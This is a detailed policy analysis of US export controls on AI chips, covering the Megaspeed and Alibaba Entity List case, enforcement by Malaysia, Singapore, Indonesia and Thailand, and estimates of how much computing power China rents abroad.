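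Bloomberg later reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, according to Free Malaysia Today. Sending advanced Blackwell chips such as the B200 to Shanghai would have required an American license. But the reporting links the data center to Huang without showing that Megaspeed shipped the chips. To establish whether it did, investigators would need the chips' serial numbers, which BIS can't freely inspect in Shanghai.

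Who owned and ran Megaspeed could matter more than either allegation. If its managers ran it from China, or a Chinese company still controlled it after 7Road sold it, the headquarters test applied to it. Suppliers would have needed a license for every advanced chip they sent to it after 17 November 2023, even if all 136,000 are still in Malaysia and Indonesia. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

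### Speedmatrix, Alibaba and Apex

Megaspeed's business in Malaysia ran through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*, Malaysia's trade ministry describes Speedmatrix as importing its own servers and AI chips and using them in data centers it rents. That makes Speedmatrix the operator. It reportedly rented from YTL, among other landlords, and used YTL's Johor site to run the chips for Alibaba that The New York Times described.

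Such a rental was generally lawful at the time. It is also slight evidence against the smuggling allegation, because chips in use by Alibaba in Johor could not also be in Shanghai. But Megaspeed had 136,000 chips, so it could have rented out some and smuggled others.

Alibaba's financing makes the arrangement harder to classify. In November 2026, Cheong and Liang (2026) traced financing from Alibaba to Megaspeed through companies in Singapore and Malaysia (*Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Internal records reviewed by Reuters give much more detail. According to The Straits Times, they often mention Alibaba's Singapore unit, Apex Enterprise Solutions, in connection with billions of dollars in refundable deposits and agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028.

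A refundable deposit, unlike a purchase price, has to be repaid, so on paper Megaspeed would bear the loss if newer chips made its servers nearly worthless. But a company with little money of its own could repay billions only from rent or by selling the servers. So if Megaspeed bought the servers with Apex's deposits, Alibaba took on much of the risk that an owner would normally carry.

Investigators would need the terms of the deposits to decide whether this was a disguised purchase. Apex was close to owning the servers if it had a claim on particular machines, sole use of them and the right to decide who got them after 2028. If it had only reserved capacity, and Megaspeed could use the same machines to serve others, Apex was a very large rental customer.

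The answer could determine whether anyone broke the law even if no chips were smuggled. BIS maintains that the headquarters test covers chips "for" a Chinese company, even if that company never owns them. If Megaspeed bought servers with Alibaba's money, at its request and for its use, they would fit that reading well. Prosecutors could then argue that the suppliers needed licenses even if every chip stayed in Johor. The defense would cite BIS's letters on cloud computing.

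Both companies deny wrongdoing. Megaspeed says it complies with all American and local laws on shipments of advanced technology. According to Bot Mutiny, it also said that the press reports lacked verifiable evidence, that it had hired outside lawyers to investigate, and that Huang left in August 2025. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights. Its denial does not address whether Apex used restricted chips without moving them, which would not have been diversion if the chips had been delivered lawfully.

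### What the listing requires

BIS filed the Entity List rule in Washington on 23 November 2026, when it was already the 24th in Singapore. The list of names, as Bot Mutiny gives it, is:

- **Singapore:** Megaspeed International, Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) and Swiftdata
- **Malaysia:** Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International
- **Thailand:** Megaspeed (Thailand)

BIS gave the same reason for all seven: a "significant risk" that they were involved, or would become involved, in diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorized uses or users. It did not say that any diversion had occurred or identify any chips, dates or sites, and its stated reason does not mention China. A server can reach an unauthorized user without leaving Malaysia, so the wording fits smuggling and an unlicensed sale for Alibaba equally well.

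That is enough for a listing, because under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company poses such a risk. A prosecutor would have to prove a violation beyond a reasonable doubt.

Anyone who wants to send a listed company an item subject to the EAR now needs a license, and BIS will presume that it should refuse. The requirement covers far more than AI chips, so Speedmatrix can't receive an American network switch or a replacement part without a license. But BIS did not order the company to hand over its chips or turn them off. The listing alone also doesn't stop Apex from renting computing power elsewhere, though the November rule on remote access can, because Apex's parent is in China.

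If Speedmatrix was serving Alibaba above the threshold when the remote-access rule took effect, it must get a license by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports. It already faces those restrictions, so the threat gives it little reason to stop serving Alibaba. BIS would have to use other means, such as fines for past violations or pressure on landlords.

The landlord DayOne Data Centers cut ties with Speedmatrix after the listing, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A landlord supplies no controlled item, so DayOne probably went further than the listing required. Its decision may end a service that BIS wants to end, but it could also make inspection harder, because Speedmatrix will have to move any servers it had in DayOne's data centers and officials will need to track them.

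Suppliers also have to work out which companies BIS meant. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, although "PT" is the Indonesian abbreviation for a limited company. The Malaysian authorities recognize only two of the three companies listed under Malaysia, according to the Taiwanese report *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (蕃新聞, 2026).

Other subsidiaries may not be on the list. Cheong and Liang reported that Megaspeed's 2024 accounts showed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets. At most five of the listed names can be subsidiaries, since one is Megaspeed itself and another belongs to Alibaba. At least two subsidiaries are therefore unlisted, unless Megaspeed has closed or sold them. They would face the same restrictions if BIS brought back the suspended Affiliates Rule.

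### The dispute over chips made in Taiwan

Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026) explains why Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wrote hours after the listing that it "has ZERO effect". When BIS listed Chinese companies over their access to AI chips in the past, it added a footnote applying a special foreign direct product rule, which extended the controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It left the footnote out for Megaspeed. Because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, McGuire concluded that the listing did not ban shipments of them to Megaspeed. He thought Commerce had either made a drafting error or weakened the listing on purpose.

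BIS rejected this. Its spokesman, Thomas Wackman, told reporters that exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed was now unlawful even if they came from factories outside the United States. A Commerce official said regulations already put all AI chips shipped abroad under the agency's jurisdiction, ChinaTechNews.com reported.

BIS has the better argument for advanced chips. The listing covers everything "subject to the EAR", and the existing foreign direct product rule for advanced chips makes an H100 from Taiwan subject to the EAR wherever it goes. A server shipped from California is subject to the EAR even without that rule, because the regulations cover all exports from the United States. McGuire's comparison with earlier listings is also weaker than it looks, because companies in China already needed a license for advanced chips from Taiwan, so the footnote mainly added other foreign-made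 goods.

The omission does matter for those other goods. Shilov (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, identified the likely gap. A chip too slow to count as advanced, made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia, may not be subject to the EAR unless it contains enough American parts. If it isn't, then without the footnote a supplier could send it to Speedmatrix without a license. Such chips are a poor substitute for B200s in training large models, but they can run smaller ones.

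McGuire's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that BIS should set country-wide license requirements instead of "playing whack-a-mole" with individual companies. The week before the listing, BIS had begun to require a license for advanced chips going to almost any buyer in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. That requirement already covered all seven companies, so for advanced chips the listing mainly turns a license that BIS might have granted into one that it will presumably refuse.

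### Seventeen months between the check and the listing

BIS agents questioned Huang in June 2025, but the agency did not list Megaspeed until November 2026. The joint statement points to the Justice Department's lead role. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reported that Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request. Prosecutors often make such requests to keep another agency from alerting a suspect or revealing evidence.

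This explanation is weaker for the period after the check, when Megaspeed knew it was under investigation. By October 2025 the public knew too, because Singapore's police had confirmed their own inquiry. BIS can also list a company during a criminal investigation, as it eventually did with Megaspeed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce, telling CNBC that many other departments had pushed for the listing while "Commerce had the pen". A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes these decisions, and it can add a company by majority vote. If the other departments were as determined as Bessent suggested, they could have outvoted Commerce. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the rules, so it has more influence over the timing than its one vote gives it.

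President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick by saying he was being careful not to upset China. That explanation fits the administration's other decisions in the period, including suspending the Affiliates Rule as part of a trade deal. It fits less well with the departments' account, because it implies that Commerce held back for political reasons. Both explanations may be partly true.

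The timing suggests that political pressure ended the delay. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). The Justice Department is also examining his dealings with her. EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026) reports that Senator Maria Cantwell challenged Commerce's handling of Megaspeed. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision within 30 days. BIS acted within two weeks of the resignation, though it announced no new discovery and cited a risk that was hardly new.

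In the meantime, Nvidia's "no sell" decision partly substituted for a BIS listing, but it bound only Nvidia. According to Crypto News Navigator, another batch of Blackwell chips reached Megaspeed around November 2025, five months after that decision. They may have come from an order already on its way or from another company's stock. If BIS had listed Megaspeed in June 2025, whoever delivered them would have needed a license.

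## What governments in Southeast Asia control themselves

The BIS agents who visited Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025 could ask questions but had no power to search the office or make anyone answer. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described the visit as a "voluntary" check.

The United States claims authority over an H100 wherever it goes, because the chip stays subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). But the host country has jurisdiction over the building that houses the chip, and it controls the company register, the customs files and the police who can force entry. Its law largely determines what anyone can find out or punish there.

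### What American officials need consent for

American officials can demand records from Nvidia, refuse licenses, put a foreign company on the Entity List and arrest people who travel to the United States. But they need the consent of the company, the host government or both to inspect servers in Johor or question a manager in Singapore.

Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a host government prevents an end-use check on a company for 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. If the government still prevents the check after another 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on the Entity List.

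Even governments willing to cooperate may not tell each other much. Singapore's police and customs service had been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025, and the US Commerce Department since 2024. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, Singapore first learned of the American interest on the day of the visit, 24 June. Its police interviewed Alice Huang that day and impounded her passport under the Criminal Procedure Code, which American agents had no power to do.

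The US and Singaporean governments describe the day slightly differently. In the American account, reported in The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026), officials of both countries carried out the check. The Singaporean ministry describes a BIS check and a separate police interview.

Singapore needed American help too. Its police wanted to compare what companies had declared in Singapore with Supermicro's records, but the ministry says Supermicro gave limited cooperation. Singapore raised this with American officials on 7 July 2025 and has asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said of the information Singapore had requested that "not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).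 This is Singapore's account. American prosecutors have their own case against people linked to Supermicro, and prosecutors often hold back evidence until trial.

Local law also affects whether the United States can extradite a suspect. Extradition treaties generally cover only acts that both countries treat as crimes. A manager in Johor who lied to Dell about where its servers were going has probably committed a crime in both Malaysia and the United States. One who openly rented 1,024 H100s to the Hangzhou company without an American license may have committed a crime only in the United States.

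### Malaysia: a permit for moving chips

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that all exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance American AI chips required a Strategic Trade Permit, effective immediately (MITI, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin*, 2025). Transshipment means moving goods from one ship or plane to another on the way to a third country.

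The announcement covered "all" such movements, but the law behind it is narrower. MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods not on Malaysia's list of strategic items. A company must notify the authorities at least 30 days before moving such goods if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse them or use them for a restricted activity.

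Two law firms connect this provision to weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) says MITI's directive is meant to restrict chips that may be used in activities related to these weapons. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that section 12 depends on knowledge or reasonable belief about a link to the spread of these weapons.

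Suppose an operator in Johor sells 16 H100 servers to a dealer in Shenzhen, who will rent them to a company that makes a shopping chatbot. The sale needs an American license and, under MITI's announcement, a Malaysian permit. If prosecuted in Malaysia, the operator could argue that section 12 never applied because a chatbot has nothing to do with weapons. Prosecutors would have a much easier case if the operator had also described the servers as "used office computers" on the customs form.

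Malaysia could remove this doubt by adding the chips to its list of strategic items, because exporters need a permit for listed items regardless of what they suspect. MITI said in 2025 that it was reviewing this step and that the permit requirement would close gaps in the meantime, according to SpaceDaily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025).

The permit requirement does not affect the rental trade. Bernama, Malaysia's state news agency, quoted the analyst Oh Ei Sun as saying that it would not affect local data centers, because it applied to the export and transshipment of chips rather than their import for use in Malaysia. If the Hangzhou company rents chips that stay in Johor, the rental is not an export under Malaysian law, as it was not under the old American reading.

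### Malaysia: advice about seven companies

Malaysia came closer to restricting rentals on 24 November 2026, the day the American listing of Megaspeed and six related companies became known in Asia. MITI announced that the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) would notify every data center operator in the country of the listing and advise them "not to host, lease space ..." the seven companies, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*.

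The BIS listing restricted sending goods, software and technology to the seven companies, while MIDA's advice also covers floor space and computing power. An operator that follows MIDA's advice would refuse to rent even one H100 to Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit. But the advice does not mention Alibaba itself, so another Alibaba subsidiary could ask for the same chips.

The advice is not a prohibition, and MITI mentioned no penalty for ignoring it, though Tan reported that the ministry said it would act against anyone who had broken a law. Operators still have good reasons to follow the advice. MIDA handles investment approvals and incentives, and an operator that defied the advice would draw attention to itself just as it needed American licenses.

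The trade minister, Johari Ghani, had similarly said on 18 November that data center operators should comply with the American rule as a whole, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He said Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew the requirements, and would ask the United States to clarify the licensing and how the rule treats services to third parties. Johari presented the rule as giving investors "clear direction".

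He was more guarded about accusations of smuggling. Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed's local unit but had not received evidence that any data center tenant had illegally traded or re-exported chips. "If they re-export, we want to know who," he said. He wanted to see the shipping manifests first. That is a reasonable standard for bringing a charge but a high one for opening an inquiry, because Malaysia's customs officers are better placed than anyone to find out what left the country.

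### Malaysia: a law on data centers

Malaysia also plans a law that would make data center operators disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*, which draws on the Malay Mail. The disclosures are partly meant to expose the diversion of chips to countries like China. Operators would also have to pay for electricity capacity they reserve but don't use.

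The import figures could be more useful than the power readings because they would give Malaysian officials a starting list for each site. They could compare that list with BIS's shipment records if the two governments agreed to share them.

Power use is a rougher guide, since a low reading can mean that servers are idle or missing. Tom's Hardware points out that a chip's actual power draw also varies, and that a law without physical audits would be easier to evade. Neither figure would show which tenant is using the chips.

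The law is also some way off, and controlling chips may not be its main purpose. Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill will go to the cabinet in 2027. The economy ministry described that bill in terms of energy, water and benefits to the local economy, and did not mention smuggling. If this is the same law, the rules on chips could be dropped during negotiations that are mostly about electricity and water.

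### Singapore: honest dealing, not American rules

Singapore distinguishes American export controls from its own laws. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Lawrence Wong said in Canberra on 24 November, adding that Singapore did not want companies to use it to get around them. The Ministry of Home Affairs calls such controls "unilateral", as opposed to controls agreed on by many countries. It expects companies in Singapore to take them into account and does not condone "fraud or dishonest practices" to evade them.

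Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act requires permits to export or transship goods on a national list, which largely follows lists agreed among groups of countries. The American entries for advanced AI chips, 3A090 and 4A090, do not come from those lists. A server can still need a Singaporean permit for another reason, such as its encryption. The act also covers unlisted goods that an exporter knows or suspects are for weapons of mass destruction, but it was not written to stop a Singapore reseller from renting chips in Johor to a Chinese company.

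Singapore has used its fraud law instead. In the best-known case, prosecutors accuse company executives of lying to server makers about who would use the machines. The case began with an anonymous tip about servers going to Malaysia and possibly beyond, and the government has stressed that no foreign state asked for the investigation.

| Date | Who faced charges | Alleged offenses |
|---|---|---|
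| February 2025 | Alan Wei and Aaron Woon of the Aperia Group, and Li Ming of Luxuriate Your Life | Fraud in buying servers |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer | Fraud |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, with more charges for the four people | False representation by the companies; money laundering or fraudulent trading by the people |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe and two companies where he held senior posts | Money laundering |

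According to the charges, between November 2023 and February 2025 the Aperia executives told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Chua (2026) also reported in *Nvidia chips case* that police had seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million.

Prosecutors allege that Li falsely told Supermicro twice in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other companies. If they are right, Li used a rental business as a cover story. The story was plausible because renting was lawful and would explain why a small company with no AI work of its own wanted so many servers.

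The November charges concern 917 servers that Shi's two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, acquired from Aperia International in 41 transactions. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) says the charges were partly for consenting to fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) says they were for consenting to money laundering by the two companies. This fits better with the police statement that Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

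Each of the 41 charges carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both, so the fines could total S$20.5 million. The fraud charges against the others carry up to 20 years in prison. Five people and six companies now face charges.

The authorities have said only that the servers probably contained goods subject to American export controls. If each of the 917 servers held eight H100s, they had 7,336 chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 116 million, nearly ten times the threshold in the November rule.

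### What the Singapore approach can and cannot reach

In a fraud case, the victim is the supplier, and prosecutors have to prove that someone lied to it. They don't have to prove a breach of American law or show where the servers are now. A buyer who told Dell that it would send the servers to Shenzhen would not have defrauded Dell, but Dell would not have supplied the servers.

American rules therefore have some indirect force in Singapore. Once a supplier asks for the written statements that BIS recommends, a false answer can be a crime in Singapore. If a Singapore reseller tells Dell that all its customers are Japanese while it is buying 128 servers for the Hangzhou company, Singapore could prosecute the reseller for the lie, even though the rental itself would remain lawful there.

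The method works less well when the reseller's plans change. If the reseller had a Japanese customer when it bought the servers and took on the Hangzhou company a year later, its original answer was true. Dell's contract could require the reseller to report new customers, but breaking a contract is not usually fraud.

In the Megaspeed inquiry, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. Police were trying to find out whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They could not prove a declaration false without records from the places the servers came from and went to.

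In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense related to the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

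Singapore has offered the United States more help with checks on chip use. Wong said it is working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", which would presumably make visits like the one in June 2025 easier to arrange. This fits Singapore's position, since American officials would apply American law and Singapore would only let them in. The mechanism would help most with the few chips that are physically in Singapore. According to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026), Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's sales in 2025 figures, but only about 1 percent of the chips were for use there. Most of the rest went straight to other countries, where Singapore has no authority to admit American inspectors.

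### Indonesia and Thailand

Indonesia and Thailand have been much less prominent in the dispute, although both have data centers with restricted chips and are on the list of countries that need licenses.

Thailand's Trade Controls on Weapons of Mass Destruction Act, in place since 2019, covers exports, re-exports, transshipments and brokering of goods that could contribute to such weapons. Officials can also intervene over unlisted goods if they suspect the goods are meant for that use. The act resembles section 12 of Malaysia's act, so it would be hard to apply to a shipment of chips for a shopping chatbot for the same reason.

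Indonesia has traditionally had no single law on strategic goods like those of its neighbors. It relies on customs law, general trade law and separate rules for items such as nuclear material. Falsely describing a server to customs is an offense in Indonesia, as it is in Malaysia and Singapore. It is less clear whether sending an H100 to China breaks Indonesian law if the exporter declares it honestly.

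None of these laws was designed to restrict renting out computing power for ordinary commercial work. When Indosat supplied chips in Jakarta to the Shanghai start-up INF Tech, the legal debate concerned only American law.

A 2020 Indonesian regulation requires private operators of electronic systems, including cloud companies, to register with the government and give officials access for supervision and criminal investigations. Indonesia wrote it to deal with online content and crime, not to enforce American chip rules. But it may give Indonesian officials a better legal route to a cloud operator's records than BIS has, if they choose to use it.

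Differences between the countries can leave gaps. Malaysia's notice advises Malaysian operators not to deal with PT Megaspeed International, which Tan describes as an Indonesian subsidiary. But MIDA has no authority over landlords in Indonesia, where the company would be more likely to want space.

### Money from both sides

Host governments have an economic reason to treat smuggling and rental differently. A server that passes through Johor on its way to Shenzhen brings Malaysia a little freight business but causes a lot of trouble with Washington. A server that stays in Johor for four years and serves a Chinese tenant generates rent and electricity sales, and helps fill a building that a developer borrowed money to build. A government can therefore crack down on smuggling and lose almost nothing.

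Malaysia needs investment from both the United States and China. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved projects, followed by China and Singapore with about RM38 billion each, Mustaffa reported. The United States accounted for about 17 percent of the RM350.4 billion approved in the whole economy, and China for about 11 percent. The Chinese share may be larger, because Chinese companies, like American ones, also invest through Singapore. A Malaysian ban on Chinese tenants would put some of this money at risk and offend China, Malaysia's largest trading partner. Malaysia offends China less by complying with an American rule and leaving the United States to enforce it.

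A Shanghai-based source who used to manage a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators may have reserved half of the electricity they signed up for with Chinese clients in mind. He thought that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen". These are one person's estimates, and he may overstate the importance of Chinese clients because he worked with them. Losing that capacity would matter most in Malaysia, which has more than half of the data center capacity under construction in a group of countries that also includes Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to figures from the research firm DC Byte published in Hürriyet Daily News.

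Sixty-two of Malaysia's 117 approved data centers are not yet operating, so lenders can still back out of many of them. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that money had not left Johor but had become "more selective", and that projects dependent on Chinese customers or without a clear way to comply could struggle to get funding. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry already faced doubts about financing and returns. Some of the projects that fail over the next year might therefore have failed anyway, though their owners will have an incentive to blame the US government.

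Industry sources told Mustaffa that data centers with established customers and a wider range of services were less exposed. American cloud companies are also better placed. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes the result in Singapore as a two-tier market, with strict licensing for local operators and exemptions for Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In Malaysia, American tenants may replace Chinese ones, which would keep the data centers full but leave less business for Malaysian operators.

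### Pressure from Washington

The United States has for some time pressured Southeast Asian governments by threatening restrictions. In January 2025, American lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter urging strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China, AsiaOne reported. *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control* (Chee, 2025) notes that Malaysia introduced its permit in July 2025, a week after reports that the United States was considering limits on chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand.

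The November rule includes a broader warning that the United States will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and could impose trade or import restrictions on them if compliance is weak, Garekar reported.

The threat of a new license requirement now works better on countries that don't yet have one. The Philippines, for example, can keep its access to chips by watching its data centers closely. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand already have the requirement, so Washington can only penalize them by refusing license applications or restricting their own exports. Export restrictions could hurt them far more than losing some data centers, because all four sell the United States many goods unrelated to AI. But that may also make the threat hard to believe, since Washington would be punishing Malaysian furniture makers, for example, over a rental contract in Johor.

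BIS can also offer rewards, and Singapore is already asking for one. Tham reported that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, on 17 November, and that the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology. It would suit both sides if BIS licensed Singaporean companies quickly and Singapore made American inspections easier. Malaysia could seek a similar deal once its operators have to report their chips.

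The United States may get less than it wants from such deals. Host governments have shown that they will punish lies, require permits for shipments and pass on American warnings. Making it a local crime to rent computing power to a Chinese company would be a much larger concession, because they would be turning away paying customers for the sake of another country's rivalry with China. They also have less reason to make that concession now that the United States requires the licenses itself.

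## How much China rents, and the case for and against restricting it

Rentals abroad may provide more than a third of the advanced computing power that Chinese companies use, but nobody has a reliable count. Operators rarely name their tenants, and the US government did not generally require them to report Chinese customers while the trade was lawful.

### The estimates

Researchers add up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. A B200 counts as somewhat more than two. The measure works better for training models than for running trained ones. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of the H100's speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it runs trained models far better than that percentage suggests.

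In spring 2026 Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at a newsletter about China, estimated the total from four sources of supply in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate, in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
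| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. For rentals, Zakaria gave each reported project a range of plausible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered deals, and ran a simulation that drew random values from those ranges. The largest uncertainty was the size of a ByteDance cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor. The result also depends partly on the multiplier, which is a guess about how much rental the press has missed.

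Nick Corvino, a colleague, separately estimated China's compute from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimates that China's known AI work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then multiplies that by five on the assumption that only a fifth of all China's chips are working at any moment. A share of 10 percent would give 5.6 million and a share of 30 percent would give 1.9 million, so the match with Zakaria's figure is weak confirmation. Companies that pay for rented chips by the hour also seem unlikely to leave four-fifths of them idle.

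Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives much wider bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower bound comes from reported deals. The upper bound is roughly what remains of the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 after subtracting chips that are not for rent or that American AI developers have reserved. Chinese companies would have to rent all of these remaining chips to reach the upper bound, and King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000.

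The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rentals abroad make up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 percent in 2027. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero cites these figures in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) and adds that Southeast Asia supplies two-thirds of the rentals. Two-thirds of Zakaria's estimate would be about 680,000 H100-equivalents, about 900 times what one data center can provide to Chinese companies without a license.

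Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 percent of live data center capacity in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 percent. Both figures cover all kinds of data center work, so they can't be converted into a number of AI chips.

### Smuggled and Chinese-made chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates more smuggling than Zakaria does. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the about 282,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales.

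Megaspeed accounts for almost two-fifths of the alleged total. Epoch AI counts about 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips as missing, because the company imported 136,000 and Nvidia found the equivalent of 86,000. That gap is smaller than the reported gap for Megaspeed's Blackwell chips alone, so the counts may come from different dates, or one of them is wrong. If the missing chips are in Southeast Asia and being used for Alibaba, they belong in the estimate of rentals instead. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them went to China.

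Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives separate evidence from trade statistics. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, but so could the way countries record trade, since an importing country often records where goods were made and an exporting country records where they went next.

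Chinese-made chips are unlikely to replace the rented ones soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

The companies that have better data on rentals don't publish it. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers, and none would answer. BIS did not begin mapping where Chinese developers rent chips until the summer of 2026, according to an August report, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

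### The case for restriction

The argument for restricting rentals depends on four claims:

1. A shortage of computing power limits what Chinese developers can build.
2. Rented chips can make up for chips that they cannot buy.
3. China's military or intelligence services could use the resulting models.
4. BIS can enforce a restriction well enough to make a difference.

There is good evidence that China is short of computing power. In July 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model because it lacked the chips to serve more users (Shen 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). David Feith, in a piece for the Hudson Institute, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites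 an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as China's entire AI industry.

Chinese developers expect the November rule to make the shortage worse. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November 2026, but a source said the new restrictions could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

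These forecasts do not isolate the effect of the rule. Z.AI was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule permits small rentals and BIS may license larger ones. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months and cites both the rule and the better prevention of distillation as causes.

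Companies' actions before the rule are better evidence than their employees' predictions. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) describes a Reuters report that some Chinese companies had asked operators to reserve capacity for them before Washington acted. They would have had little reason to hurry if they could easily have gotten the same computing power at home.

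A shortage can also make developers more efficient. In November Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters and said a new design let it match models about three or four times as large. A restriction is therefore more likely to slow Chinese developers than to stop them.

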